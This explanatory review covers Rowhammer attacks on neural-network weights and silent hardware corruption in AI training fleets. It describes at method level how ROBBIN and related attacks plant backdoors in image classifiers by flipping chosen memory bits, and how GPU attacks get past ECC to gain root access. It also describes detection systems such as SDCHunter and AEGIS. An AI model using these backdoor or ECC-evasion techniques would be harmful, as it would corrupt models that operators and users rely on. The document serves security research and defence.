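DeepHammer, a 2020 attack by Yao, Rakin and Fan, used Rowhammer to flip bits in a model's weights on a working machine. The model ran on the main processor with its weights in ordinary main memory, and the attack aimed only to lower its accuracy. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) group DeepHammer with three later attacks, Don't Knock, OneFlip and ROBBIN. All four place chosen parts of a model in memory that is prone to bit flips, but the later three plant a backdoor.

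*Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) reports tests of six DDR4 chips in which weak cells were sparse. One chip averaged about 101 flips per 4-kilobyte page, which holds 32,768 bits, and another averaged about 14. Mapping 128 megabytes of memory took 94 minutes.

With so few weak cells, an attacker can usually flip one chosen bit in a page but not two. An area of 128 megabytes has 32,768 pages. If the 14 flips per page are spread evenly across bit positions, each position can flip in about 14 of those pages, and in the direction the attacker needs in about seven. For two chosen positions, the expected number of suitable pages is 7 × 7 / 32,768, or about 0.0015. The attacker would have to map around 670 such areas, or 86 gigabytes, to find one suitable page. The Don't Knock attack is therefore designed to need only one flip per page.

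Hammering a page to flip a chosen bit also flips other weak cells in that page. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) reran the Don't Knock method against an 8-bit VGG-16 image classifier. On one memory module, they planned 112 flips, one in each of 112 pages, but hammering produced 3,409. The backdoor worked on only about 63% of images with the trigger. OneFlip, which needs a single flip in simulation, fared worse on ordinary images, where accuracy fell from 93% to 75%, 53% and 67% on three modules.

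Roy and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves, using hammering settings chosen for their own method. Gentler hammering flips fewer unwanted bits, so the older attacks might do better with settings chosen for them. Still, the flip counts in the simulated studies leave out most of the damage a real attack can do.

### A backdoor fitted to one chip

In ROBBIN, Roy and colleagues first map every flip that hammering reliably produces in a given memory module, then design the backdoor around that map, including the unwanted flips. This works because the pattern of flips stabilizes with enough hammering. The number of flips in a memory row still varied a lot between attempts after 100 to 200 refresh periods of hammering, but it was stable by 500.

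The experiment used three 8-gigabyte DDR4 modules in a desktop computer and mapped about one gigabyte of each. In the mapped part, 7.1% of pages had weak cells on the SK Hynix module, 36.7% on the Micron module and 60.9% on the Samsung module.

The search has two stages. The first gives every bit *b* of the model a score *s*(*b*), which multiplies the gradient of the bit's weight by a factor for the bit's position. Then, for each page *p* of the model and each page *i* of the memory, it computes

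*r*(*p*, *i*) = Σ *s*(*b*),

where the sum runs over the bits that would flip if *p* were stored in *i*. A weak cell that only goes from 0 to 1 has no effect on a stored 1, so that bit doesn't count. Suppose a memory page has three weak cells, under bits with scores of 5, 2 and 40, but the third bit already has the value that its cell flips to. The sum is then 7.

These scores are crude because they ignore whether a flip moves the weight in a useful direction and, for 8-bit weights, rank the top bit, which changes the weight by 128 steps, below the bottom bit, which changes it by one. The second stage partly makes up for this by trial and error. For each model page, starting with the most promising, the program takes the 20 memory pages with the highest sums, applies all the flips that each would cause, and runs the altered network. It keeps the memory page that most improves the backdoor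 without pushing ordinary accuracy below a set limit, and it stops once the backdoor works often enough.

Roy and colleagues then carried out the attack by hammering memory. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-20, a small classifier from the same family as ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The table gives results across the three modules.

| Network and format | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Triggered images put in the attacker's class |
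|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, INT8 | 90.7% | 85.4% on average | about 90% |
| ResNet-20, FP32 | 90.2% | about 85% | about 90% |
| VGG-16, INT8 | 93.6% | 91.4% on average | above 90% |
| VGG-16, FP32 | 93.3% | above 85% | above 90% |

Accuracy was above 83% in every test. The INT8 attacks on ResNet-20 used 13 to 16 memory pages and 70 to 86 flips, and those on VGG-16 used 22 to 48 pages and 201 to 434 flips.

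The bit flips account for only part of the success rates. The trigger is a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image. Without any bit flips, the patch caused ResNet-20 to assign 49% of images to the attacker's class in FP32 and 62% in INT8. The flips on the Micron module raised these shares to 90% and 95%. An attacker who can put the patch into the victim's images therefore has a fair chance of success without attacking the memory.

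Roy and colleagues also tested an 8-bit ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The trigger worked 97.7% of the time, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. These accuracy figures probably count an answer as correct if the right class is among the model's top five guesses, since ResNet-50's first guess is normally right for about 76% to 81% of ImageNet pictures. The researchers leave language models to future work.

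The attacker needs an account on the victim's machine, a copy of the model's weights, time to map the memory and some control over where the weights are placed in it. The backdoor stays in memory until somebody reloads the model, which removes every trace of it. An auditor who loads a fresh copy from disk would find nothing wrong, even if the copy in service had been misclassifying images for weeks.

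A defender can use the same kind of map to keep weights off weak pages. On the Micron module, this restored ResNet-20's accuracy to 91% and left only the effect of the patch itself. The defender would have to give up 7% of the memory on the best of the three modules and 61% on the worst.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues, from the same university group, extended the attack to an integrated GPU, a graphics processor that shares a chip and main memory with the main processor. The attacker hammers memory from the main processor, and the GPU then reads the altered weights. Across three networks in two formats, the backdoor worked on an average of 88.9% of images containing the trigger, and accuracy on ordinary images averaged 86.3%. That accuracy fell most in an FP32 ResNet-50, from 96.1% to 85.1%.

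The BridgeHammer attacker has to pause the victim's program twice while it prepares the model. On Linux, an ordinary user can pause only their own programs, so the attacker would need the victim's account or administrator rights. An attacker with that access may have easier ways to alter a model.

### Eight flips on a workstation GPU

Most large models run on separate GPUs with their own memory, which an attacker can't hammer from the main processor. Hammering from the GPU is harder than from a CPU because the GPU doesn't expose where data is physically stored, its memory takes about four times as long to respond, and that memory is refreshed more often, which leaves less time to cause a flip. In the GPUHammer attack, Lin and colleagues worked out the memory layout by timing accesses and hammered from many threads at once, which activated rows five times as fast as a single thread could.

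A Rowhammer attack on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 gigabytes of GDDR6 memory, caused eight bit flips in four banks, each in a different row. Error correction (ECC) was off during the attack.

An attacker with eight weak cells can't target the most damaging bits of a model. In FP16, however, flipping the top exponent bit of almost any small weight does enough damage, so the attacker needs only one weak cell in the right position within a 16-bit number. Lin and colleagues used such a cell to lower the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80 percentage points with a single flip. On their project website, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) report that accuracy fell from 80% to 0.1% in the most extreme case.

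The result partly depended on the card. Only one of the 16 bit positions does this damage, and it has to flip from 0 to 1. If weak cells had random bit positions and flip directions, about 22% of cards with eight weak cells would have a suitable one.

GPUHammer reports eight bit flips, all on the A6000. Some press reports credit it with finding 1,171 on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, but that number must come from later work, because GPUHammer was the first paper to report any flips on a discrete GPU.

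NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by advising customers to turn on ECC. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* lists the products concerned, including workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell. NVIDIA wrote in its notice that the researchers had shown that ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem", as quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026).

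The advice to turn on ECC was reasonable for the flips then known, because they came one to a row and ECC repairs single flips. But Lin and colleagues had assumed that ECC was off and left attacks on protected GPUs to future work, so nobody had yet tried hard to defeat it.

### From damaged models to control of the machine

Three attacks published in April 2026 instead flip bits in the GPU's page tables, which the GPU uses to translate a program's memory addresses into physical locations. They are GDDRHammer, by Hu, Brown and colleagues; GeForge, by Wan, Guo and colleagues; and GPUBreach, by Lin, Yan and colleagues.

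A flip in a page-table entry makes one of the attacker's addresses point to the wrong place. If the attacker has placed another page table there, the attacker's program can rewrite that table and give itself access to all GPU memory. The attacks then reach the host computer's main memory and gain root access, the unrestricted rights of an administrator. TechSpot described the new attacks as significantly more severe than the 2025 one.

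Attackers who can write anywhere in GPU memory do not face the limits that shaped DeepHammer and ROBBIN. They can give any weight of a model on the same GPU any value, whether or not it lies on a weak cell, without causing unwanted flips. They need only a few usable flips to gain this access.

The host's IOMMU (input–output memory management unit) is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge gained control only with the IOMMU turned off, while GPUBreach worked with it turned on.

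Bit flips in GPU memory were still rare. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares the average number of flips per bank published for each attack on the A6000: 2 for GPUHammer, 2.2 for GeForge, 5.6 for GPUBreach and 94.8 for GDDRHammer, which hammered a row from both sides. At these rates, two flips almost never fall close enough together to defeat ECC, and turning ECC on stopped all four attacks.

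### GPUThor and the flip count

A hammering program has to divide its accesses between the row that causes the bit flips and decoy rows, which keep target row refresh (TRR) from detecting the damaging row. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier GPU attacks activated the damaging row about as often as each decoy, and so wasted many of their activations on decoys.

GPUThor divides its activations unequally between rows, favoring the damaging row. Lin and colleagues found that TRR on these cards probably acts only about once every 72 refresh intervals, so the attacker can activate the damaging row for longer stretches and still evade TRR. They also had to stop the GPU from merging repeated requests for the same row into one activation. They think this merging had undermined a similar attempt in GeForge. Their program activated the damaging row about 110,000 times in a refresh period, 6.6 times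 as often as GPUHammer. The most sensitive cells needed only 12,300 to 15,800 activations to flip.

They tried both techniques on four workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, hammering four banks of each for 24 hours per bank with ECC off.

| Card | Flips with GPUHammer's technique | Flips with GPUThor | GPUThor flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | 22 | 57,247 | 114,488 |
| RTX A5000 | 658 | 94,389 | 377,552 |
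| RTX A4500 | 19 | 18,756 | 75,024 |
| RTX A4000 | 23 | 18,192 | 72,768 |

The last column is extrapolated, since four banks hold only a quarter or half of a gigabyte on these cards. The paper's headline claim of up to 23,500 times more flips compares GPUThor's result on the A5000 with GPUHammer's original result on a different card, the A6000. On the same A5000, the improvement was 143-fold, and on the same A6000 it was 2,602-fold.

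With ECC off, the page-table attack took about 22 hours on the A6000 using GPUHammer's technique, with most of that time spent looking for a usable flip. GPUThor cut this to 1.1 minutes, and it took about a minute on each of the other cards. At the A5000's rate, the memory holding a 14-gigabyte language model would contain roughly five million weak cells. But Lin and colleagues attacked page tables, not model weights, so nobody has directly measured what GPUThor's flips would do to a language model.

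### With error correction turned on

The flips were now dense enough for more than one to fall within 16 bytes, the amount of data that each error-correcting code protects on these GPUs. With ECC off, Lin and colleagues found 387 cases of two flips within 16 bytes and two cases of three across the four cards. ECC would have had to handle these errors if it had been on. CyberInsider (2026) incorrectly presents them as errors that ECC failed to handle.

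The researchers tested only their own laboratory's A6000 with ECC on, because the cloud provider from which they rented the other three cards offered no way to enable it. In the paper's conference version, hammering four banks produced 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct and one silent error. In August 2026, The Hacker News had reported 11 detected errors and one silent error from a single bank in a day. The larger campaign found no more silent errors than the smaller one, so they may be rarer than the August report suggested, though one event is a poor basis for estimating a rate.

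In the silent case, three bits flipped in one ECC codeword, ECC wrongly changed a fourth, and the program kept running. Each codeword covers 16 bytes of data, enough for eight 16-bit weights, so an error of this kind in a model would put at most four wrong bits into a group of eight weights.

Errors that ECC detects but can't repair are also dangerous. The GPU is supposed to stop every program running on it when such an error is found, but Lin and colleagues found that this takes about 10 milliseconds, during which the attacker's program can keep using the corrupted data. That's long enough to gain root access if the error is in the right place in a page table. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable for this attack.

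The route to root access through detected errors worked only with the IOMMU off, because the attacker had so little time, but the route through the silent error worked with it on. Finding suitable cells without setting off a detected error took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

Lin and colleagues' page-table attack worked on all four cards with ECC off, but they showed root access with ECC on only for the A6000. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* wrongly states that the attack gives root access on all four with ECC on. The A5000 would probably be easier to attack than the A6000 because it had far more double flips, but Lin and colleagues could only estimate how it would behave. They also assumed for this experiment that the attacker was the only user of the GPU. They did not demonstrate an attack on another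 customer's model with ECC on.

An attacker who only wants to disrupt service has an easier job. Each detected error stops all work on the card until someone resets it, and the A6000 produced about one an hour. Lin and colleagues calculate that at this rate, with a typical repair time of 0.3 hours, a cloud machine would be out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The card flagged itself for replacement after the ninth such error in one bank, which took less than 18 hours to reach.

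### Which GPUs are at risk

All the GPU attacks require the attacker to run a program on the GPU. The program needs no special privileges, but someone who can only send prompts to a hosted model can't run one. The possible attackers are customers who take turns on a shared GPU, users of a shared research cluster, and anyone who gets malicious code into someone else's job.

Lin and colleagues also tested several cards besides the four vulnerable ones and found no flips. These included newer cards with GDDR6, an RTX 4090 with GDDR6X, and the A30, a data-centre GPU with high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Another was the A10, also a data-centre GPU, from the same generation as the vulnerable cards. The A10 has GDDR6, according to OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing resources for research. The memory type alone therefore doesn't determine whether a card is vulnerable. The A10 result also contradicts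 the paper's statement that the attack worked on every GDDR6 card of that generation in the tests.

This is limited reassurance for operators of data-centre GPUs. The tests covered one gigabyte per card and used patterns the team had developed on the vulnerable cards. Lin and colleagues write that the other cards may have a different form of TRR, which a more sophisticated attack might get around, or may not be vulnerable at all. HBM is not immune to Rowhammer. The GPUHammer paper cites experiments with special test equipment in which bits in HBM2 chips began to flip at around 20,000 activations. The GPUThor tests did not include the A100 or the H100.

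HBM3 and GDDR7, the memory in newer GPUs, have extra error correction inside the memory chips. Researchers have caused flips in DDR5 main memory, which has similar protection, but nobody has yet shown flips on these GPUs.

No Rowhammer attack on a model outside the laboratory is publicly known. TechSpot wrote in July 2025 that nobody was actively exploiting the GPU weakness, and OSG's notice of August 2026 mentions no incidents. An attack on a card without ECC could easily go unnoticed, because the flips disappear when the operator reloads the model. ECC would make an attack harder to hide, at least with current techniques, which cause dozens of detected errors for each silent one.

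### NVIDIA's advice and the researchers' reply

NVIDIA published new guidance in August 2026. According to OSG's summary, the company still wants customers to turn on ECC but no longer presents it as enough. It also advises them to enable the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review who shares each GPU, and use data-centre products where they need more assurance. CyberInsider reports that NVIDIA also points out that no bits flipped on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices tested. NVIDIA has said since 2025 that the risk varies with the memory device, the platform and the settings (The Hacker News, 2025). The experiments support this, since results differed between cards.

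Lin and colleagues call ECC an insecure defence for GPUs. They recommend codes that can repair several flips at once and the newer memory standards that count activations for each row. Manufacturers would have to provide both. Stronger codes would also use more memory and slow work further than the present one, which already takes up 6.25% of GDDR6 memory and slows some work by up to 10%. For now, an attack on the A6000 that would otherwise take one minute still needs days of preparation when ECC is on.

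Monitoring would catch many attacks but miss some. GPUs retire a damaged memory row only after detecting an error, so a silent error doesn't trigger retirement. Silent errors do add to the count of corrected errors, but there they look like successful repairs, and the counter largely stops working after a few thousand entries.

NVIDIA and the researchers disagree most about the IOMMU. NVIDIA says a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the path to root access. That holds for the route through detected errors, but Lin and colleagues gained root access through the silent error with the IOMMU on. Either way, the IOMMU protects the host computer's memory and does not restrict what a program does inside the GPU's own memory, where the weights are.

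## Silent corruption observed in large training fleets

Companies that run large fleets of processors regularly find some that miscalculate without any attack. Most of the published evidence on AI hardware comes from training, where one job runs on thousands of chips for weeks and engineers watch the results closely.

### Faulty processors at Google and Meta

In *Cores that don't count* (2021), Govindaraju and colleagues at Google described "mercurial" processor cores, which had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally gave wrong results in service, often with no other symptom. Google did not publish exact rates, but the blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes the paper's estimate of "a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines". One faulty core made matching mistakes in encryption and decryption, so data it had encrypted could be decrypted correctly on that core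 but came out as nonsense on any other.

Meta, then called Facebook, published a detailed case in the same year in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021) traced files missing from a database to one core of one processor. The decompression program first calculated each file's size and skipped any file whose size was zero. The faulty core calculated 1.1^53, rounded down to a whole number, as 0 instead of 156, although it got 1.1^52 right (142). It made the same mistake every time, and the machine's logs showed nothing unusual.

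Tests on hundreds of thousands of Meta's machines detected hundreds of faulty processors, roughly one per thousand machines. According to Dixit and colleagues, this rate is orders of magnitude higher than simulations based on radiation predict.

### Counts from Llama 3 and Gemini

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) and similar experimental studies examine how hardware errors affect a model during training. Developers' own reports mainly indicate roughly how often the errors occur.

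Google expected silent data corruption to disrupt training of its first Gemini models every week or two, according to *Gemini* (2023), which does not give the number of chips. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs and counted 419 unexpected interruptions during a 54-day period. About 78% of them had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) counts six of the interruptions as cases of silent corruption.

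Google looked for these errors with deterministic replay, which repeats a computation under conditions where healthy hardware gives bit-for-bit identical results, so any difference points to a fault. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how the training system immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared checksums from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of all steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed hardware corruption, or about one in 6,700 of all steps. Finding the faulty machine could take engineers many hours in earlier runs, but took a few minutes with the new system.

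Meta has since published figures for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) attribute 37 of 678 unexpected interruptions to numerical failures or silent corruption, all traced to seven machines. Each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights in a two-trillion-parameter model suddenly jumped in value by more than ten million. Meta now runs the same short training job on individual machines, with every source of variation switched off, and looks for machines whose checkpoints differ from the rest.

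### How 23 faulty GPUs behaved

Zheng and colleagues examined the 23 faulty GPUs from ByteDance's clusters to learn what was wrong with the chips, which counts of interruptions don't show. Ten had failed stress tests built from real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted training jobs.

Only 25% of the faults appeared in tests before the GPUs went into service. Another 25% appeared in the first two months, 10% more within six months, and 40% around a year after deployment. (These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of 23 GPUs. They do fit 40, the number of faulty GPUs that ByteDance's diagnostic tool had found when the team submitted the paper.)

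The dates are limited evidence of wear because they record when somebody first detected an error, which may be long after the fault began. A GPU that has miscalculated once in a billion operations since it left the factory could easily run for a year before anyone noticed. The rising error rates of individual GPUs and the vendor's analysis are better evidence that the circuits had degraded. Whether a fault was present from the start or developed later, an operator can't rely on a clean test on delivery to show that the chip works correctly a year later.

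Whether a faulty GPU made an error depended heavily on the computation it was running. Four of the 23 first failed in ordinary matrix multiplication, and the team tested those four in six number formats. One failed only in FP32 and another only in FP64, a 64-bit format. The other two failed in FP32, FP64, INT8 and TF32, a shortened version of FP32. All four multiplied correctly in BF16 and FP16, which are common in language-model training, so a test that used only those two formats would have passed all four GPUs.

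Whether a faulty GPU gave wrong results could also depend on the input values. In another experiment, Zheng and colleagues had three faulty GPUs multiply FP32 matrices filled with numbers from different ranges. Two gave wrong results in every range, while the third failed only when the inputs fell within certain ranges. The third GPU's errors were below 0.001, small enough for later calculations to mask, whereas one of the others produced errors in the thousands.

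Like the ECC error counts, the temperatures, clock speeds and status registers of the faulty GPUs looked the same as those of healthy ones. The only way to catch such a fault was to check the results. When the team replayed the workload that had triggered the alert, some GPUs gave a wrong result every time. At the other extreme, the error appeared in one replay in 100 million.

### Ten runs from one checkpoint

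In one of ByteDance's cases, an intermittent fault made the loss spike suddenly during a training run. The loss spiked again when engineers restarted the job from the same checkpoint on the same cluster, which made the problem look like a software bug or an unstable model.

The third and fourth runs went normally, and the engineers began to suspect the hardware. The loss then spiked again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, but at different steps from the first two. This strengthened their suspicion, because a software bug usually shows up at the same point each time. They stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective.

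Zheng and colleagues estimate that if a faulty GPU visibly disturbs one training step in 10,000, finding it by rerunning the job takes about 2.9 times the computation of the whole training run.

### How SDCHunter finds the faulty GPU

ByteDance's diagnostic tool, SDCHunter, compares the bits of intermediate results instead of loss curves. This works only if healthy GPUs produce identical bits, and by default they don't. Floating-point addition rounds after each operation, so the result depends on the order of the additions. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 still gives 256. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258, which BF16 can store exactly.

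In a large cluster, the order of additions can change when a network card fails or when the software picks a faster route for the data. ByteDance therefore fixes the order, the random seeds and the choice of algorithms throughout training, so that a replay repeats the original run exactly. The team measured a change of less than 0.01% in the time per training step.

When something looks wrong, SDCHunter divides the cluster into two halves, each with complete copies of the model. It runs both halves on the same data from a recent checkpoint and compares hashes (short fingerprints) of the numbers that pass from one group of layers to the next. If the hashes differ and it's unclear which half is right, the tool runs another copy on spare machines and uses the majority result. This takes fewer than 100 training steps. The operator can then remove the suspect group of machines and resume training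 within an hour.

That group may still contain many GPUs. The tool replays the problematic step on it and on a healthy group, this time recording a fingerprint for every intermediate result. It then traces the first operation whose fingerprints differ to the defective GPU. Collecting this much detail from the whole cluster would add 684% to the running time and could also hide the fault. Two of the faulty GPUs made fewer errors when the team monitored them closely, probably because the monitoring changed the timing of operations.

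By the time of the paper, SDCHunter had found 40 faulty GPUs. Zheng and colleagues report that it detects 100% of confirmed cases, but these appear to be the same 40, so the figure mostly reflects how they chose the cases. SDCHunter caught 91% of the errors the team injected. Its search takes fewer than 100 steps. If the rarest errors appear in only one replay in 100 million, the search could not catch them unless each step repeats the faulty operation a huge number of times.

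The tool also depends on a visible symptom, because nobody starts the search if a GPU corrupts training without causing a crash or a noticeable change in the loss.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

A second ByteDance system, AEGIS, checks calculations continuously during training. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and use in production. AEGIS mainly checks matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the computation in a language model.

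The check relies on a simple identity. Let **1** be a column of ones. Multiplying a matrix by **1** adds up each of its rows, and for any matrices *A* and *B* of suitable size,

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**).

On the left, the GPU multiplies the matrices and then adds up each row of the product. On the right, it first adds up each row of *B* and then multiplies *A* by the resulting column.

Suppose *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product *AB* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), which add up to 41 and 93. For the other side, the rows of *B* add up to 11 and 15, and multiplying *A* by that column gives

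1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.

If a faulty GPU returns 30 instead of 22, the first row of the product adds up to 49 instead of the expected 41. The mismatch reveals the error and shows which row is wrong.

The check adds little computation for large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, and the check requires only about 17 million more, plus some additions.

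Errors can cancel, though. If the GPU adds 8 to one number in a row and subtracts 8 from another, the row sum stays the same. Checking column sums as well catches this case. However, *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) points out that four equal errors with alternating signs at the corners of a rectangle leave every row and column sum unchanged. In the example, a product changed to (27, 14) and (35, 58) would pass both checks. Giving each position a different weight in the sums catches this pattern, but more elaborate patterns can still go undetected.

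A more basic limitation is that the check assumes *A* and *B* are correct. If a weight in *B* has already changed in memory, both sides of the equation use the wrong weight and still match. The check can therefore detect a GPU's multiplication errors, but not a bit-flip attack on the stored weights.

### Why low precision blurs the test

The two sides match exactly with whole numbers, but floating-point rounding makes them differ slightly even on a healthy GPU. AEGIS therefore needs a tolerance loose enough to avoid constant false alarms but tight enough to catch real errors.

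Rounding in BF16 can hide large hardware errors. Between 512 and 1,024, for example, BF16 can represent only multiples of 4, so storing a number in that range can change it by up to 2. In a row of 4,096 such numbers, the rounding errors partly cancel, but the sum will typically still be off by about 74. A hardware error that changes one of the numbers by 50 would be indistinguishable from rounding error in that sum.

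Lei and colleagues get around this by having AEGIS take its row sums from FP32 values, before the last rounding. These values are available because the GPU's matrix units multiply BF16 numbers but add up the products in FP32, and round to BF16 only when they write out the result. In tests with artificial errors about as large as the usual rounding difference in the FP32 sums, the FP32 check caught 98% of the errors and the BF16 check caught none. The BF16 check worked reliably only when errors were about 10,000 times larger, and it never located a fault in production.

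AEGIS uses a related identity for attention, the operation by which a language model decides how much each token should draw on the others. Attention stores these shares in a matrix *P*, and each row of *P* adds up to 1. When training computes gradients, one step is

*dV* = *P*ᵀ*dO*,

where *dO* is the gradient coming in, *dV* is the gradient going out and *P*ᵀ is *P* with its rows and columns swapped. Because the rows of *P* add up to 1, each column of *dV* must have the same sum as the matching column of *dO*. Many mistakes in the earlier steps that produce *P* would break this equality, so one inexpensive comparison covers several operations.

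### From a suspicion to a confirmed fault

When a checksum fails, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation before reporting a fault. It saves the row with the largest discrepancy, along with the inputs needed to recalculate it, and queues the case. GPUs in a large training job often have to wait for data from one another, and AEGIS repeats the calculation during these gaps. If the new bits differ from the saved ones, it reports a hardware fault; if they are identical, it attributes the discrepancy to rounding. After a suspicious result, AEGIS temporarily raises its tolerance so that one noisy operation doesn't fill the queue, then lowers it again when suspicious results subside.

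AEGIS also checks calculations that training already does twice. To save memory, training software discards many activations and recomputes them when it needs them for the gradients. Under deterministic settings, the two results should be identical, so AEGIS keeps a fingerprint of each and reports a fault if they differ. This works for many operations besides matrix multiplication and doesn't have to allow for rounding differences.

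Both methods may miss a GPU that always makes the same mistake. AEGIS appears to repeat a suspicious multiplication on the same GPU, since it relies on the weights still in that GPU's memory. A fault like the one in Meta's processor, which turned 1.1^53 into 0 every time, would give the same wrong answer twice and go undetected. Lei and colleagues report that every fault they saw was intermittent, but that may be partly because their system is better at confirming intermittent faults.

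One of these GPUs had a very intermittent fault. The team trained a small language model on it 50 times with identical settings, and the loss differed in only one run. They traced the problem to a matrix multiplication and repeated that operation 920,000 times. Where the correct value was about −8.6 × 10^20, the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

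### Eighteen incidents in 35 million GPU-hours

AEGIS monitored ByteDance's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and detected 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. It detected 12 of the incidents by comparing repeated calculations. It ran the checksum test on only a sample of the operations to limit the slowdown in training, which was 0.86%. Checking all the matrix multiplications added an average overhead of 2.35% in a test on up to 1,024 GPUs.

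The 18 detected incidents amount to one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible training failure, so an operator who relied on such failures would notice a problem about once every seven weeks.

The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta described took about 21 million GPU-hours. Salpekar and colleagues report 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for the later job. If each server had eight GPUs, the job's 678 interruptions correspond to roughly 74 days, or 57 million GPU-hours.

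| Training jobs | Incidents | GPU-hours per incident | Interval on 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 6 | 3.5 million | 14 days |
| Meta, later job on 32,000 GPUs | 37 | 1.5 million | 6 days |
| ByteDance, with AEGIS | 18 | 1.9 million | 8 days |

The three rates are surprisingly close, given that they measure different things. Meta counted interruptions, and its 37 include numerical failures such as NaN results. One bad machine can also interrupt a job several times before engineers find it. Most of ByteDance's 18 incidents did not interrupt training until AEGIS reported them. The rates suggest that incidents occur days to weeks apart on a cluster of this size, but they are not comparable enough to rank the companies.

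AEGIS found 13 incidents at ByteDance in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs, which is plausible, though with so few incidents, chance could explain part of it. If they are right, the fleet started with a backlog of undetected faults, and a fleet without this kind of monitoring may still have undetected faults.

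Thirty-five million GPU-hours is about 4,000 years of running time for a single GPU. Thirteen faulty GPUs in that time is a rate of about one in 300 per year.

AEGIS missed at least one defective GPU, whose fault appeared in a part of the model that AEGIS did not cover. The team found it by other means. They also replayed whole training tasks from time to time and found no differences, but those tasks might not trigger a fault that needs particular inputs. AEGIS issued 21 warnings about unusual results that it had not confirmed. Eleven came from GPUs that proved faulty. Six came from a single GPU over one month, and no offline test could reproduce its problem. Three came from the first phase of training, when the numbers are less stable.

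### Two figures for standard diagnostics

Operators normally check GPUs with the vendor's diagnostic software and with stress tests. The two ByteDance studies seem to disagree about how well these checks work. Zheng and colleagues report that they miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues report that the vendor's diagnostics find about 70%.

The reported detection rates differ mostly because they come from different studies. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the vendor's tools found 30% of the faulty GPUs, and a public stress test called GPU-Burn found 20%. The best offline method, which searches for inputs likely to expose errors, found 37.5%. The 70% figure comes from an earlier ByteDance paper. When Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's tests themselves on eight machines with known faults, the tests found two, or 25%. AEGIS found all eight in ten training runs on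 each machine, although no single check found all eight.

Lei and colleagues attribute the gap to screening. ByteDance tests every GPU before it joins a training cluster, and all eight machines had passed. If 100 faulty GPUs arrive and the test detects 70, the remaining 30 have faults that it is bad at detecting, so running it on them again will find few. A test's recall can therefore be 70% for new arrivals and much lower for GPUs already in service. However, a GPU that was healthy on arrival may later develop a fault through wear that the test can detect.

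Finding two of eight is compatible with a true recall anywhere between about 3% and 65%, because the sample is so small. The result still agrees with the other team's 30%, and these lower figures are the relevant ones for judging whether a GPU now running a model is sound.

### Memory faults and other gaps in the evidence

Nearly all of these faults were in the arithmetic. Zheng and colleagues rule out memory as the source of their cases because ECC protects it. But one of the eight machines in the other study had a memory fault. The GPU stored an intermediate result in its high-bandwidth memory and read it back with one bit changed, and ECC reported no error. The result was not a weight, but weights are stored in the same memory.

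Lei and colleagues also describe a GPU whose memory fault the vendor's software had already reported. After a reboot, the GPU passed every offline test. A month later, AEGIS detected errors on it again, and the vendor's software reported the same fault. These cases show that ECC does not catch every memory error in ordinary operation, but they are too few to estimate a rate.

The arithmetic faults also differed from random single-bit flips. In one GPU, a single execution unit failed, and only when it used its matrix hardware. The wrong numbers appeared at regular intervals across the output, usually four in a row. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) likewise found, in gate-level simulations of a GPU, that single-bit flips made up a minority of the errors and that errors tended to form patterns. Experiments that flip one random bit at a time therefore imitate a defective chip poorly.

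Both detailed studies come from ByteDance. They share six authors, may include some of the same GPUs, and do not name the GPU models. A company with newer chips, better cooling or lighter workloads might see a different rate, and Zheng and colleagues expect the timing of faults to vary with such conditions. The counts include only detected faults, so the true rates are higher by an unknown amount.

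All the figures for AI chips come from training. Models that answer users run on similar hardware, but their operators have no training loss to watch. These models don't compute gradients, so they don't repeat the calculations that accounted for two-thirds of AEGIS's detections. Checksums on matrix multiplication would still work, but neither study tested them on a model in service.

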